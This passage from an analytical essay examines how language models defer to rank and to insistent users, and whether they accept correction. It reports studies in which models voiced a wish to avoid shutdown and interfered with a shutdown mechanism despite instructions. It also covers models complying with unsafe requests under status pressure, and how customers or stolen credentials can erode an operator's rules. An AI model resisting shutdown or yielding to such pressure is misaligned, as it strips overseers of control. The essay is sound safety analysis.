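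| Model | Persuaded by subordinate | Persuaded by superior | Complied with subordinate | Complied with superior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5% | 26.6% | 7.0% | 9.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25.0% | 30.9% | 8.1% | 11.5% |
| Phi-3 Medium | 18.3% | 24.7% | 6.4% | 8.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.9% | 18.5% | 5.8% | 7.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.5% | 23.2% | 6.1% | 9.8% |
| GPT-5 | 15.7% | 18.2% | 5.2% | 7.4% |

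Superiors did better in every comparison, but the gaps are small (1.6 to 6.4 percentage points for persuasion and 2.0 to 3.7 for unsafe requests). Some figures are also uncertain. The paper elsewhere gives the larger Llama's compliance gap as 1.1 points instead of 2.1, and the verdicts of GPT-5, the judge, matched human annotators' only about 80% of the time. Status may have influenced the judge too, since a conversation can reveal who holds the higher rank.

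The persuasion gap may be partly reasonable, because the researchers matched topics to the agents' professions, and a lab director probably knows more than a lab technician about running a laboratory. But this doesn't justify deferring to managers on unsafe requests, since a manager's rank doesn't make a forbidden request any safer.

It is less clear whether this is deference, because the researchers told the models which characters to play, and a convincing junior employee gives way to the boss more often than the boss does to them. Vijjini favours imitation as the explanation, and told Science News (*AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates*) that models copy the dynamics of the human conversations they learn from. The two explanations are compatible, because a model asked to play a subordinate must draw on what it has learned about how subordinates behave.

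To separate role-playing from deference, researchers could leave the model in its ordinary role as an assistant and have users mention their rank. If the gap between superiors and subordinates disappeared, it would have come from the part the model was playing. In the closest existing test, small models agreed with self-described experts about as often as with self-described beginners, but that test varied expertise rather than rank and concerned facts. The study that found the gap also changed both agents' ranks at once and didn't include a comparison between equals, so a reader can't tell whether superiors were more persuasive or subordinates were easier to persuade.

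Preference training doesn't seem to have created the gap. In Mistral 7B, the persuasion gap rose from 3.4 points after supervised fine-tuning to 3.8 after DPO, while the compliance gap fell from 3.6 to 3.4. In a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, the persuasion gap rose from 2.7 to 2.9 and the compliance gap fell from 1.4 to 0.6. None of these changes was significant. Vijjini and colleagues conclude that the effects come mainly from pretraining and the context of the conversation, but they tested no base models, so supervised fine-tuning could also be responsible.

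Telling the models not to show the effect only partly worked. The smaller Llama's persuasion gap between superiors and subordinates shrank from 6.1 to 4.9 points. GPT-5's gap almost vanished, but only because the instruction made it resist nearly all persuasion instead of just disregarding rank. Subordinates then succeeded 1.6% of the time and superiors 1.8%.

Barkett's thesis, *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), found a much larger effect between equally capable models that could revise their ratings towards a partner's. Their rates of deference differed by 35 percentage points depending on status. When one model was more capable, capability mattered more than status. Giving the more capable model a high rank made it defer less, but giving the weaker model a low rank did not make it defer more, so status seems to work partly by making high-ranked models less responsive to others.

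### Whether models accept correction

The most important instruction an overseer can give a model is to stop. Perez and colleagues, whose 2022 study found that large models sided with users, also asked models whether they wanted to avoid being shut down. Models expressed this wish more often after more RLHF. In one sample, a model objected that it could no longer be helpful if it was shut down. Christiano's basin argument depends on an agent that wants what its overseers want, including their wish to correct it. Rewarding these models for pleasing people had evidently not taught them to want this.

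The result describes what models said, mostly in answer to multiple-choice questions that another model wrote. None of the models had a chance to resist anything. When a model is trained to play a helpful assistant, its answers may also come from the many stories in which a machine pleads for its life. The models are now four years old and date from before developers published detailed rules on shutdown.

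*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) restates conditions that Soares and colleagues proposed in 2015 for an agent that accepts correction. The agent should shut down when asked. It should not stop people from pressing its shutdown button or try to get the button pressed. Any agents it creates should be just as open to correction.

Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish found in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025) that several leading models of the time sometimes interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task, even when explicitly told not to. In the worst case, a model did so in 97% of trials, but the rate depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. Training had rewarded the models for completing tasks, and a shutdown would have left the task incomplete. The result therefore fits the view that models learn what earns a high score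 at least as well as it fits a fear of being switched off, so it doesn't show that the models wanted to survive.

Models were consistently less likely to allow the shutdown when the instruction to allow it was in the system message than when it was in the user message. This is more troubling for anyone relying on a hierarchy, because a model that had properly learned OpenAI's ranking should have done the reverse, or at least made no distinction.

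### Whether a ranking can repair deference

If preference training teaches models to go along with whoever is speaking, it may weaken the authority of the people who are supposed to be in charge, because they are usually absent. The bank wrote its rule months ago, while the customer is in the conversation, objecting to it. Obedience is useful to an overseer only if the model obeys the right person. A model that shut down for anyone who asked would satisfy the first of Soares and colleagues' conditions, but a sentence on a web page could switch it off.

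Training the ranking explicitly helps, as Wallace and colleagues showed, but it may only cover up the model's underlying tendency to give way to insistence. Suppose training gives the bank's rule a lead of 6 in log-odds over the customer's request, and the customer's insistence removes 2.5 of it. The model still follows the rule 97% of the time. But if 100 customers each try once, and their attempts are independent, the chance that it never gives way is only about 5%. Without the effect of insistence, the chance would be 78%. A firmer ranking makes failures rarer, but a determined attacker needs only one, so it is still worth reducing the tendency itself.

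A ranking also applies to channels, and people can gain access to channels meant for someone else. OpenAI's 2025 Spec describes the user role as both a channel for end users' messages and a catch-all for data that someone wants the model to read. It notes that a model may be unable to tell whether there is a user separate from the operator. Anyone who types in the user channel gets the user's authority, including someone using a stolen password. The software around the model is responsible for checking identity.

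A model can also defer to a lower-ranked person by accepting their interpretation of a rule. The Spec requires models to judge the intent behind a rule and whether an instruction might be a mistake, so a persistent customer could argue that the bank never meant its rule to apply to worried relatives. OpenAI anticipated this and told models not to let lower-ranked messages influence how they interpret higher principles. That instruction is sensible, but to follow it, a model must already be able to resist the pressure it is meant to protect against.

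Ranking whose instructions a model should follow doesn't determine whose beliefs are true. A user is normally entitled to ask for a sign, for example, but a model that rightly complies could still print the user's factual mistake on it. All 18 models in the Pander Score study followed users' beliefs more closely when carrying out tasks than in conversation.

The ranking also needs someone at the top, usually the company that trained the model. *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* argues that the Model Spec attracted little interest because AI systems had so far been chatbots, but that its contents, especially the chain of command, will matter more once AI is a large part of the economy and the military. A model that follows its chain of command perfectly is only as trustworthy as whoever controls the top of it. Anthropic tries to address this with instructions for a stolen or misused Claude,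 but they require the model to recognise that the people giving it orders have no right to do so, and those people have a strong incentive to claim that they do.
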